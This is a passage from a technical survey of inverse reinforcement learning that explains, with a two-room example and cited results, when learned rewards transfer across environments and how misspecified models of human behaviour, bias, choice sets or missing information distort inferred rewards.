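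The method shows how people differ, but it doesn't resolve the critics' objection, because a weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward and still gives each agent a complete ranking of all options. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone means the same thing by each value, which they acknowledge may not be true in a multicultural society.

### Approximations and alternatives

A reward function can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe anyone's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept rewards for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They also value rewards for being compact, because a full list of someone's comparisons between possible futures could represent gaps in their preferences but would be impossibly long and give little guidance in a new situation. It is less clear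 how well rewards approximate people's values outside such limited tasks. Skalse and Abate leave open how much regret could result from forcing a task with several objectives into a single reward.

Alternatives to a reward function also have to be learned from what people do or say. A machine that follows the norms of a good assistant needs evidence of those norms, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to raters' judgements of helpfulness as much as to other behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information about concepts like helpfulness, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned from human text. But people also write for many reasons besides stating their values accurately.

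One advantage of norms over hidden preferences is that people can settle some norms by agreement. The people affected by an assistant can debate whether it should refuse a certain request and adopt a rule, but no vote can establish what Bob wants. Even with agreed rules, an assistant has to work out what each user is trying to achieve, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still have it infer goals and preferences from what the user does.

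## Does a reward learned in one environment hold in another?

The views described so far mostly agree that a machine can do well in the environment where the demonstrations took place. A softmax expert's behaviour there determines how all policies rank, so a machine can choose well using any reward that fits that behaviour. A learner that only matches the expert's totals also does well, without knowing the true reward. The views disagree about what happens when the machine has to act in a different environment, which is usually the reason for learning a reward.

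### Rewards that fit here and fail there

Skalse and Abate prove that watching one expert in one environment guarantees nothing about any other environment. They score how differently two rewards rank the policies in a given environment, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the exact reverse. If the new environment's dynamics differ from the old ones in even one state, then for any observed behaviour, there are pairs of rewards that explain it equally well but score 1, or as close to 1 as we like, in the new environment. The person may want one reward in such a pair while the machine has learned the other, and the machine would then rank the policies the person likes least highest.

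They prove the same result for the discount factor. If the machine plans with a different discount factor from the expert's, the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour again include opposites. The only exception is an environment where no action affects what happens next. Both theorems cover all three standard behavioural models.

A reward learned in one environment can fail in another even if the two are nearly the same. Suppose the door of room A sticks once in a hundred tries. An observer might learn a reward that adds 990 for every failed attempt to leave and subtracts 10 for every successful one. On average these extras come to 0.01 × 990 − 0.99 × 10 = 0, so they have no effect on the person's behaviour. Then someone oils the door and every attempt succeeds. Under the learned reward, going to B and staying there is now worth −10 + 9 = −1, while never leaving A is worth 0. The machine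 stays in A, with a regret of 9. If the door had stuck only once in a million tries, a bonus of about 10 million for failing would have led to the same regret. The closer the environments are, the larger the rewards must be to cause this regret, but the theorem puts no limit on their size.

A reward learned from an expert with one discount factor can mislead a machine that uses another. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can go straight to its destination or visit another state on the way. Suppose we add 900 to the reward for entering the intermediate state and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. For an expert with a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss of 1,000 is equivalent to losing 900 on entry, so the two changes cancel. For a machine with a discount factor of 0.91, it is equivalent to losing 910, which makes the detour look 10 worse than it is. With a discount factor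 of 0.89, the detour looks 10 better than it is.

The theorems concern the worst case over all rewards, so they show that bad rewards exist among those that fit, but not that an algorithm would pick one. Such rewards can also be implausible, since few people would get 990 units of satisfaction from a stuck door. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who expects the true reward to be simple, or to be zero almost everywhere, and who searches only for rewards of that kind. If transfer works for every reward of that kind, the probability that it works is at least the probability that the true reward is of that kind. They leave the details to future work.

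### The two rooms after the swap

Transfer can also fail with ordinary numbers. Suppose a machine learns the shaped reward from the first section, which gives 9 for "move" in A and −9 for "move" in B. It then acts in the altered house, where "stay" in A leads to B and "move" leaves it in A. It chooses "move" forever, because the learned reward gives it 9 at every step. Under the person's true reward it earns 0, although it could have earned 9.

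We can also write the same shaped reward on transitions between rooms instead of on actions:

| Transition | Shaped reward | Action in the original house | Action in the altered house |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | stay | move |
| A to B | 9 | move | stay |
| B to B | 0 | stay | stay |
| B to A | −9 | move | move |

With this version, the machine in the altered house chooses "stay", receives 9 for arriving in B and remains there, which is what the person would want. The additions still cancel along any path, whichever actions produce it, so this form of shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best as long as the discount factor stays the same.

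The machine therefore failed because its reward assigned the 9 to an action that mattered only for the state it led to, not because of shaping itself. Storing a learned reward by state and action builds the old environment's dynamics into it.

Storing the reward by transition avoids this, but it assumes that the reward depends only on the two rooms and not on the action. Without that assumption, the reward when "stay" takes the person from A to B could be anything, because nobody saw that combination in the original house. The assumption is wrong for someone who values the action itself, and behaviour in the original house can't show whether the person does.

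### Rewards that depend only on the state

A stricter assumption is that the reward depends only on the current state. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proved that this is enough for transfer if the training environment meets a technical condition. If the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state and lead to the same softmax policy in such an environment, they lead to the same policy under all dynamics. The condition holds, for example, if every state is reachable from every other and the agent can stay put in each. The two-room house meets this condition. A state-only reward that fits the person's behaviour there gives B exactly 1 more than A, and a machine that maximises it goes to B in the altered house too.

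If the true reward ignores the action, a learned reward that works under all dynamics must ignore it too. It can still depend on the next state, as the shaped reward in the table above does. Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the current state, but this is slightly too strong.

Their algorithm, AIRL, applies the idea to tasks too large for tables. It trains a policy to behave like the expert, and a second model, the discriminator, to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. The discriminator gives each step the score

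f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and judges that the step came from the expert with probability exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)), where π is the policy in training. The function g is the learned reward, and h absorbs any shaping. Without this split, the discriminator's best score is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. This is the reward from the first section that describes a person who only wants to go on acting as usual.

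In the 2017 experiments, that simpler version often just mimicked the expert after the dynamics changed, whereas g led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if each action has a certain outcome and the true reward depends only on the state. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still relies on the second condition.

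Unlike many assumptions in this field, this one can conflict with the data. If the reward in the two-room house depends only on the room, the right action is worth 0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)) more than the wrong one in both rooms, so the person should choose correctly equally often in A and B. Someone who found walking through the door tiring would leave A less readily and stay in B more readily, and so would choose correctly more often in B than in A. But equal percentages don't prove that the reward depends only on the room, because someone with the shaped reward also chooses correctly 71% of the time in each room.

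### How different must the training environments be?

An observer can watch experts in two environments instead of restricting the reward. With unlimited data, this determines the reward up to a constant if the environments pass Rolland and colleagues' rank test. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that passing the test guarantees little when the data are finite.

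In their example, adapted here to the two rooms, the person ends up in A 75% of the time whatever they do. A softmax expert then chooses each action half the time, whether they love B or hate it. In a second house, they end up in A 25% of the time, except that one action in A makes ending up there very slightly more likely. The two houses pass the rank test however slight this effect is. But if the person loves B, a reward with the wrong sign, under which they hate it, still fits the first house perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third house, where choices do matter, a machine with this reward keeps leaving B.

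Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail rank test with an angle. An expert's behaviour in one environment cannot reveal changes to the reward that potential shaping produces under that environment's dynamics. We can picture each environment's set of such changes as a flat surface, with both surfaces passing through the same point. Observing both experts rules out every change except those that lie in both surfaces, which always include adding a constant. Apart from that shared direction, the smallest angle θ between the surfaces measures how well the two experts complement each other. If θ is zero, some change other than adding a constant is undetectable in both environments, and the rank test fails. If θ is small, some such change is almost undetectable in both.

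They prove that if each expert loses at most ε compared with the best policy for the learned reward, then a machine using that reward in any other environment with the same discount factor loses at most

ε / (C × sin²(θ/2))

under the true reward, where C depends on the environment and on how random the expert is. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large.

C can be extremely small. For an environment the size of the two-room house, with rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula gives a bound of more than 10¹⁵ times ε. The bound gets looser as the expert becomes less random, and the proof doesn't work for an expert who never makes mistakes. They present this as a worst-case guarantee and leave open when the constants can be improved.

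Their simulations were more encouraging. Two experts with the same reward crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The researchers then tested the learned reward in a south wind, and on a windless grid where each action had another action's effect. With stronger training winds, the angle was larger and the reward transferred better.

They also show that if rewards are bounded, a reward learned from a single expert in one environment works approximately in any environment that is similar enough. The bound is why this does not contradict Skalse and Abate. In the example of the sticking door, the harmful reward gave 990 for a failed attempt. If no reward can exceed 1, the observer could wrongly subtract at most about 0.01 for a successful attempt, and the machine still goes to B when someone oils the door.

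*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the new environment is known in advance. There is one expert, and the target environment may have different dynamics, a different discount factor or a different temperature. If the reward is estimated first and then used for planning, any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. The paper's method solves both steps together, which cancels the main effect of that error, and tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. The expert's data have to cover the situations that the machine will meet in the target environment.

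This improves the estimate of the reward that a convention picks out, but the convention can still be wrong. Under either earlier convention for the two-room house (staying has reward 0, or the rewards in each room sum to 0), a machine in the altered house stays in A forever, however accurate the estimate is.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

If demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to change, the learner can choose the environments itself. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the first guarantees on how many demonstrations this takes. Its motivating examples are a robotics lab that can change an object's weight or friction and a driving simulator that can change the road conditions, where every demonstration needs a skilled human operator.

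The learner has a fixed list of environments. In each round it picks one, and the expert demonstrates the task there. At first the learner goes through the list in order, because it has too little data to choose well. Once it has a reliable estimate of the reward, it calculates how much small changes in the reward would change the expert's behaviour in each environment. It then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward for which it has the least evidence.

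Villin and colleagues prove that after this first phase, the loss in the worst environment on the list falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Twice as many demonstrations therefore halve the bound. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the first phase. (The loss here includes the entropy bonus of a softmax agent. For reward alone, the bounds described earlier fall more slowly, as 1/√n.)

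For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term. It reflects the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect the expert's behaviour in any of the listed ones. Reducing this term requires a better list of environments, not more demonstrations.

The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner collected 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, and the researchers then tested it in 1,000 environments it had never seen. They used two kinds of list, one in which all the environments differed to a similar degree and one in which some were nearly alike and others very different. The comparison included an earlier method by Buening and colleagues, which picks environments where the current reward estimate is predicted to do worst, and RIME, which trains one policy to imitate experts under many dynamics.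 GAIL is an adversarial method designed to imitate behaviour, not to recover a reward.

| Method | Loss in the worst unseen environment (× 100), evenly varied list | The same, unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Buening and colleagues' method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
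| RIME | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Learning from varied environments helped most when the list was evenly varied. In that case, learning a reward from all ten environments cut the loss to about a sixth of the loss with one, and how the learner chose among them mattered little. Active choice helped more when the list was uneven, because going through the list in turn wastes demonstrations on environments that are nearly alike.

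The single-environment results count against the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning. On both kinds of list, a reward learned in one environment did worse in new ones than copying the expert's actions. This is consistent with the theory, since many rewards fit one expert's behaviour and the algorithm may return a bad one.

GAIL did poorly because its discriminator, once fully trained, gives every action the same score, which makes it useless as a reward. Fu and colleagues had already pointed this out.

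In the second experiment, the expert had to reach one of three goals in a maze and wait there, and the learner could choose among 100 mazes. When the learner chose the mazes from the start, it performed as well after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when it went through the mazes in turn. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. The learner often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the squares it could reach equally.

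The version that did best in these tests skips the first phase, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires a longer first phase than seems necessary in practice. Their experiments use only small environments that fit in a table.

### What would settle the question for people?

The experts in these experiments were computer programs that followed the assumed behavioural model and shared one reward across all environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantees to experts who depart somewhat from the model, as do Villin and colleagues, but the departure adds an error that grows with its size. Both papers also define the reward on states and actions, so the guarantee of transfer to any dynamics doesn't cover someone who values getting from state A to state B, regardless of the action used.

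A driving simulator would allow a direct test with people. Researchers could record the same drivers in several road conditions, learn a reward from some of those conditions and use it to predict how each driver behaves in the rest. They should compare these predictions with those of a copied policy, since copying did well in the table. If the reward predicted better, and its advantage grew with the angle between the training conditions, that would support the theory. If the reward predicted worse than copying even after varied training, then either the behavioural model or the assumption that what people want stays the same would probably be wrong.

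Outside the laboratory, researchers have to wait for a change such as a new tax or a road closure. They can learn a reward from behaviour before the change and check its predictions afterwards. A failed prediction is hard to interpret, because people may have changed what they want in the meantime, or may still be adapting. A successful prediction supports the reward only for similar changes. If a reward correctly predicts how drivers respond to a higher petrol tax, that is weak evidence that it captures what they would want from a machine that could redesign the city.

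In Villin and colleagues' model, the dynamics and the chosen features determine which parts of a reward an environment can reveal, whatever the expert wants. Anyone who can describe the old and new environments can therefore calculate, before observing any behaviour, whether the new one depends on parts of the reward that the old ones can't reveal. If it does, more demonstrations in the old environments won't help, and the missing information has to come from an assumption or from asking people. The calculation requires a model of the new environment, which is hardest to provide for a machine whose actions will transform the world around it.

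## How wrong can the model of the human be?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the observer knows how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Nobody has an exact model of this for people, and probably nobody ever will. If a nearly correct model led to a nearly correct reward, this would be tolerable, because better psychology would steadily improve the inferred rewards. But a tiny error in the model might instead ruin the reward. Theorists have proved results in both directions, and they disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the reward and measure the harm from a wrong model differently.

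### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe the situation with two behavioural models. The person acts according to one model, g, while the observer assumes another, f. The observer sees the behaviour and returns some reward that would produce it under f. The assumed model is ε-robust to this error if four conditions hold:

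1. Every reward the observer could return is within ε of the true one.
2. The same would be true if f were correct.
3. The person never behaves in a way that is impossible under f.
4. The two models really do differ.

We use the distance from the previous section, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in exactly the reverse order. To compute it, we first remove potential shaping and next-state redistribution from each reward by taking the smallest reward that differs from it only in those ways. We then rescale both results to length 1 and halve the distance between them. Two rewards at right angles, where one gives no information about the other, are 0.71 apart. A reward that makes all policies equally good is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't.

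### The temperature is the only safe error

Skalse and Abate prove that the optimality model is not robust to any error. If we want the right ranking of policies, the model fails the second condition even when it is correct, because an optimal expert's behaviour fits rewards that rank the other policies differently. If we only want the right best policies, every departure from the model still leads to a wrong answer for some reward. Suppose the person in the two-room house likes B but sometimes wanders out by accident. An observer who assumes that all their choices are optimal must conclude that leaving B is exactly as good as staying.

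The two softmax models do better, because both recover the right ranking when the observer assumes the wrong temperature, but not under any other error. Suppose the person's temperature is 2 and the observer assumes 1. The person chooses correctly 61% of the time, and the observer infers that a step in B is worth 0.5 more than a step in A, when the true difference is 1. Halving every reward doesn't change the ranking, so the mistake is harmless. The real temperature may depend on the reward, as it would for someone who takes more care when more is at stake, but it has to be the same throughout the task.

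Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person is more attentive in B, with a temperature of 1 in A and 0.3 in B. They choose correctly 71% of the time in A and 95% of the time in B. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 everywhere infers that leaving B is worse than staying by 3, when it is really worse by 0.9. By the observer's figures, moving back and forth between the rooms has a regret of 14.2 and never leaving A has a regret of 9. The true regrets are 4.3 and 9, so the observer ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

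The observer still gets the best policy right. Skalse and Abate show that if we need only the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for exactly those people who take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This condition is much weaker, but real people can fail to meet it. The dieter fails because she takes the muffin on most days, though she would be better off with the soup by her own standards. A maximum-entropy expert can fail too, because someone who allows for their own future mistakes may choose a safe action more often than the best one.

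### A slightly wrong discount factor or environment

Behavioural models also contain a discount factor and a belief about the dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in either can lead to an inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one. The discount factor theorem covers every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, and the dynamics theorem covers every model in which next-state redistribution leaves it unchanged. All three standard models meet both conditions.

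Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes it is 0.91. Under that assumption, one reward that fits the person's behaviour perfectly gives −910 for moving from A to B, about 91 for each step of staying in B, about 1,001 for leaving B, and 0 for staying in A. A machine that maximises this reward with the correct discount factor never leaves A, and its regret is 9. It stays because the rewards for remaining in B forever are worth 910 from the first such step, or 819 when discounted back to the move one step earlier, which is less than the 910 lost by moving. Going back and forth between A and B also gives a negative total.

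In this example, the machine would have done fine if it had also used the wrong discount factor. But the theorem holds whichever discount factor we use to judge the result, because the person's own reward might be the one with the large numbers. The proofs use pairs of nearly opposite rewards that produce identical behaviour. No reward is close to both, so the observer's answer can be far from the truth if either could be the true reward, or if the observer could return either.

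Errors about the dynamics work the same way. An observer who wrongly believes that the door of room A sometimes sticks could infer the reward that the previous section gave for the sticking door. With that reward, a machine stays in A when the door works. The mistake has the same effect as learning the reward in an environment with different dynamics and then using it in the real one.

Restricting the possible rewards can prevent this. If the reward can depend only on the room, the observer with the wrong discount factor infers that a step in B is worth 0.99 more than a step in A, an error of about 1%. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions may avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the true reward must then satisfy the restriction.

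A wrong discount factor is a realistic worry because economists' and psychologists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. There is also good evidence that people don't discount by a constant factor. Many psychologists prefer a hyperbolic model, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Whether a similar theorem holds for that model is an open question.

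### Small changes in behaviour

A model of the human can be inadequate even if its predictions are always close to what people do. Skalse and Abate prove that close predictions are enough exactly when very different rewards always lead to clearly different behaviour, and that no continuous behavioural model has this property. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward change behaviour only slightly, which is true of both softmax models. The result also applies to observers with a perfect model but limited data, because they can only estimate the policy.

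In the two-room house, for example, someone with a temperature of 1 who likes B very slightly, with a reward of 0.01 for each step there, heads for B or stays in it 50.2% of the time. Someone who dislikes B equally slightly does so 49.8% of the time. Their rewards are exact opposites, with the largest possible distance of 1, but it would take well over 100,000 observed choices to tell the two people apart reliably.

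Skalse and Abate note that their proof only shows a problem for rewards very close to zero. They think that few people have such rewards and that algorithms are unlikely to return them. Someone with a reward of 0.01 for B also loses little if a machine gets the sign wrong, since their regret is at most 0.09.

Requiring every reward to have some minimum size does not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that it remains even if all rewards have the same size, because shaping can make a reward large without making the person care more. If we add a potential of 10 for room B to the reward of 0.01, the person gets 9 for entering B, about −1 for staying there and about −10 for leaving, but still behaves almost as if tossing a coin. A minimum size would help only if we measured the reward's size after removing the shaping.

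### Bounds that shrink with the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, although they begin with a negative result. They show that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The observer sees them pick 1 and infers that they like high numbers. The person actually likes low numbers but overrates a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the observer happened to record.

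Their main theorem rules out such cases by assumption. Let θ be the true parameters of the reward and θ̂ the inferred ones. Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions for the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. The constant c describes how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the parameters change, and it has to be above zero for both the real and the assumed behaviour. Roughly, this means that an action which becomes less popular as a parameter rises never becomes popular again. That sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues give a small grid where it fails, because going up is best when the reward for the goal is below 4 or above 6 and not in between.

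We can apply the theorem to the person whose temperature is 2 when the observer assumes 1. The only unknown is the reward for B, which lies between −1 and 1. The divergence is 0.023 and c is 0.048, so the inferred reward can be wrong by at most 0.98. The actual error is 0.5. But if the reward for B could lie between −10 and 10, c would fall to 0.0001 and the bound would exceed 20, the largest error possible. c falls because someone with very strong preferences almost never chooses the option they value less, so their behaviour barely shows how strong those preferences are.

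Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can cause, and their bound is proportional to the size of the mistake. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91 in the two rooms, the bound is 4.4 but the actual divergence is about 0.00001, so the mistake is harmless here, but the bound is far too loose to show it.

This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's because the two make different assumptions and measure error differently. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best. If the reward could include potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour, c would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply. They also limit the size of rewards, which excludes the rewards in the hundreds that made the wrong discount factor so damaging, unless the person's real preferences are tiny by comparison. They measure error by how far the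 parameters move, so rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for B count as very close, although they are as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's measure.

Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters is a poor guide to whether maximising the inferred reward is safe, that a unique best reward is rare in practice, and that it is unclear when the condition on c holds. The first objection is less serious when preferences are weak, because even getting the sign wrong does little harm. It would matter more if a machine later used the same reward to make decisions with much higher stakes.

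Villin and colleagues measure lost reward directly. They extend their guarantees for choosing training environments to an expert who behaves as if pursuing a slightly different reward. When the learned reward transfers, the bound on lost reward is the same as before plus a term proportional to the expert's own loss in the worst training environment. A machine that learns from a nearly optimal expert therefore performs nearly optimally too. More demonstrations don't reduce the extra term. When the only mistake is in the temperature, the term grows with the square of the mistake, so small mistakes add very little to the bound.

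The assumption is narrow, however. The same substitute reward must explain the expert's behaviour in every environment, which excludes people who misjudge some environments more than others. The substitute must also be extremely close to the true reward. With the settings of Villin and colleagues' experiments, the theorem allows a difference of at most about 0.000005 for rewards with parameters of length up to 1, so it covers a temperature error of roughly 0.0005% for a reward of length 1. The real tolerance is probably much larger, but nobody has proved this.

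### Which biases do the most damage?

Hong and colleagues tested their theorem in three grid worlds where a simulated person could head for a distant goal past lava or settle for a smaller reward nearby. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others undervalued the future. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew smoothly with the divergence between the person and the model of them.

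They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Many players misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the recordings and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to make models of increasing accuracy. As the model got closer to the imitated behaviour, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, with no sudden failures. These results are encouraging, but in every experiment the unknown reward was a single number, so the ambiguities that the negative theorems depend on could hardly arise.

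In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a wider range of biases. They changed the equation an optimal agent uses to compute values, one part at a time, to produce people who are optimistic, short-sighted, averse to losses or convinced that they control chance events. Each person had one of 64 possible rewards in a random environment with ten states, and the observer computed the probability of each reward from up to 30 recorded steps.

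An observer who treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the initial probabilities. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noise. This fits the theorems, in which a wrong temperature is harmless, unlike a wrong kind of model.

With the correct model, it was often easier to infer rewards from biased people's behaviour than from rational people's. Every bias except the one based on loss aversion revealed more about the reward, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver about to merge. A rational driver merges in the same way whether or not they care about speed, because overtaking wouldn't be worthwhile in the end. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like going fast, so their behaviour reveals whether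 they do.

### Options the person never had

An observer can also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

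To measure the damage, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava. The person picked the best route on their own list, while the robot assumed a different list. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real list, so it can be negative:

| Robot's version of the list | Could the person choose the best route? | Average regret |
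|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some routes | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some routes | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns every harmful case into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is 0 when the two lists are equally likely to be the person's and the person would choose the same route from both.

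The last row is different because the person's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list. The robot then infers the opposite of the truth, for example that the person prefers long routes with as much lava as possible. One of the 24 trials had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for about half of the 2.06 average, so that average is only a rough figure. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, since that makes the worst case less likely.

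### Information the person had or lacked

People's choices also depend on what they know. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

The opposite mistake is common with medical records, where doctors know things that were never written down. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, standard methods infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time, though it is equally possible that they always choose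 correctly.

Benac and colleagues ask how much hidden information it would take to make the experts look nearly optimal. Their method first learns one reward from the recorded data. It then freezes that reward and finds the smallest adjustment to it, separately for each patient, that explains the remaining choices. They tried it on intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, where doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither:

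| Information available to the method | Choices matched by one shared reward | Choices matched after adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and uninformative measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The better match is expected, because the method fits each adjustment to the same choices it then explains. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative: they fell by more than half when the method had the useful measurements and hardly changed when it had only the uninformative ones. In simulated navigation tasks, where the researchers knew which facts were missing, the adjustment was also larger when two independent facts were missing (2.7) than when one was (1.1 or 1.2).

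The adjustment of 5.6 that remains with all the measurements could reflect what doctors saw at the bedside, mistakes, or doctors with different priorities. The method can't distinguish these explanations because it assumes that the doctors are nearly optimal.

### Long plans in short records

Some behaviour makes sense only as part of a plan that takes longer than the period recorded. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day, but a small error in how it represents the plan could bring its accuracy below 99%. An algorithm that selects models by predictive accuracy would then choose the one that is completely wrong about what the person wants.

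More data of the usual kind may not help. Internet companies have brief records of many people, but few that follow one person through a whole plan. If two people do different things on the same day, they may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Even long records can have systematic gaps. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or job the student was studying for.

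Steinhardt and Evans also simulated Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last. After six days, a model that treats her as optimal apart from random noise gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it on the ninth day, the most likely explanation under this model becomes that her choices were mostly noise, and the estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that she doesn't care. Both models easily predict what Alice will do next on most days, so they differ mainly in what they imply about her values.

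As one remedy, Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100. But the observer needs some idea of the person's plan to know which predictions those are, and a record that ends on day 60 doesn't show what the person does on day 100.

### A test with people

Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward. Researchers could ask participants what they want, but they would need another behavioural model to interpret the answers. Paying participants for what they achieve in a game partly solves this problem. Participants may also care about other things, such as finishing early, but if researchers randomly assign them to groups with different payment rules, those motives should be about the same in every group. The rewards inferred for two groups should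 then differ by the known difference in their payments.

For each participant, researchers could measure how far the participant's choices diverge from what the model predicts given the known payments, and how much the participant loses compared with the best policy. They could then have a machine maximise the inferred reward and measure its loss too. If the machine's loss shrank steadily along with the divergence, that would support Hong and colleagues. If the machine lost about as much as the participant, the guarantee from Villin and colleagues would hold well beyond the tiny errors it covers. If machines often lost far more than participants whose behaviour the model had predicted almost perfectly, the failures that Skalse and Abate describe would be a practical problem.

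The Lunar Lander experiment came close to this, but it pooled ten players into one policy and inferred only one number. A decisive version would need a reward function with many unknowns, including rewards for particular actions and for moving between particular places, because the harmful ambiguities can't arise without them. It should also repeat the inference with a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9, or with a slightly wrong account of the game's physics, and measure how much more the machine loses.

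## Can the model of human error be learned from data?

To do better than the people it learns from, a machine needs some model of their mistakes. Hardly anyone disputes this, but researchers disagree about whether that model can be learned from data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't be learned from behaviour alone. In practice, nearly every method adds something to the behaviour, such as a list of known biases or a few tasks where researchers already know the reward. The important questions are how much researchers have to add and whether they could really know it.

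### Writing the errors down by hand

The oldest approach uses kinds of error known from psychology. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation, and inferred these errors together with the people's preferences. In their main example, someone walks through a small town to have lunch at either a vegetarian café or one of two branches of a doughnut shop.

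Temptation comes from hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose that k = 1, that a doughnut shop gives a reward of 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and that a café two steps beyond it gives 2 and then 6. The café is better overall, by 8 to 4. Eight steps before the shop, the café still looks better, by 0.68 to 0.51, but at the shop door the doughnuts look better, by 7 to 2.2. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change, and so sets out for the café but ends up eating doughnuts. A sophisticated planner foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

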